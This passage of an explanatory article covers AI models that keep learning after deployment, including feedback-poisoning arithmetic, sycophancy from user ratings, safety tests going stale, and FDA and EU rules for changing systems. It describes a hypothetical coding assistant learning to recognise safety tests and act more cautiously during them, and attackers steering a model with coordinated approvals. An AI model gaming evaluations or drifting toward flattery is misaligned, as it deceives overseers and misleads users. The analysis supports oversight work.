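Fast updates nearly eliminate the error on the popular question and more than double it on the obscure one. The model improves when w is below p and gets worse when w is above p, and the update speed only determines how quickly this happens. To make the model worse from the start, the attacker needs about 360 approvals per batch on the popular question but only 2 on the obscure one.

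These numbers are invented, and a real model would probably learn less from 15 approvals than from 1,010. A developer who updates weekly could also make larger changes each time. Ignoring feedback on questions that few people rate would stop this attack, but errors on obscure subjects would then stay locked in.

Feedback can also do harm without an attacker. If the model starts out wrong only 1% of the time, the same honest users will make it worse, because they approve the wrong answer 5% of the time. Learning from users works best where they know more than the model or can see the result, as a programmer can when code fails to run. It works badly where a wrong answer is more pleasing than the right one, which was a weakness of OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

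### When safety tests go out of date

Safety testers usually assume that the model in service is the one they examined. The Oxford initiative argues that this assumption fails when a model learns in use. A government institute might test and report on a model M, but M would no longer exist once its weights changed, and users would encounter M′, M″ and so on.

The initiative imagines three ways a coding assistant could drift without anyone attacking it. It might learn about hacking from security researchers who discuss software flaws for legitimate reasons. It might find that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so gradually refuse less. Or it might learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use. Testing more often could make this last problem worse if the model also learned from the tests.

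These are thought experiments, but Composer really did drift in this way when it increasingly asked questions instead of editing. Cursor tests every checkpoint, which partly addresses the problem. However, its tests have to fit into a five-hour cycle, and a two-week outside audit would end about 67 checkpoints after the one it examined.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.1 percentage points. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would probably dismiss the difference as noise. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the refusal rate would be 10 points lower. To notice the decline, the developer would have to compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference.

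The Oxford initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and re-evaluating it if it goes further. Other proposals are to log what the model learns, to keep safety behaviour in a separate, fixed part of the model, and to give regulators continuous access. Developers could also check after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed.

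### How regulators treat models that change

The Oxford initiative includes the EU's AI Act among the rules that assume a clear line between development and use, which is only partly right. The EU has rules for systems that keep learning, as does the US regulator of medical devices, and both allow changes that the developer has described in advance.

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise any change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan" the FDA has already authorised. The current guidance for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law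 Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA's December 2024 guidance covered both changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically, which the agency calls "continuous learning". It recommended that manufacturers set the criteria for an acceptable update in advance and test the update on data not used in training. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan for updates can face legal action, including seizure of the device.

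The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a plan should list specific, limited and verifiable changes, such as better performance for a defined group of patients. It should also state how often updates may occur and whether they apply to every device or only locally. If a manufacturer foresaw that its device might do badly for older patients, it could retrain the device and release the fix under the plan. An error that nobody foresaw would probably take longer to fix, because a change outside the plan needs a new submission and authorisation first.

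The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to systems it classes as high-risk, which include medical devices and systems for hiring or assessing credit. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. Under *Article 43.4*, changes that a system makes as it learns don't count as substantial if the provider defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128* describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

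The Act also requires developers of learning systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppose a bank's model wrongly rejects applicants from one district. The bank never finds out whether they would have repaid, so its new data cover only the applicants the model accepted. Further training on those data cannot correct the mistake and may reinforce it. Similarly, a filter that learns from what it lets through gets no data on the items it wrongly blocked.

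Article 15 also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate, whether or not a system keeps learning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The EU attributes the compliance problems that led to this amendment partly to delays in preparing technical standards. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices. A company that launches a hiring system in early 2027 and lets it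 learn from its own decisions will not yet have to meet the Act's requirement on feedback loops.
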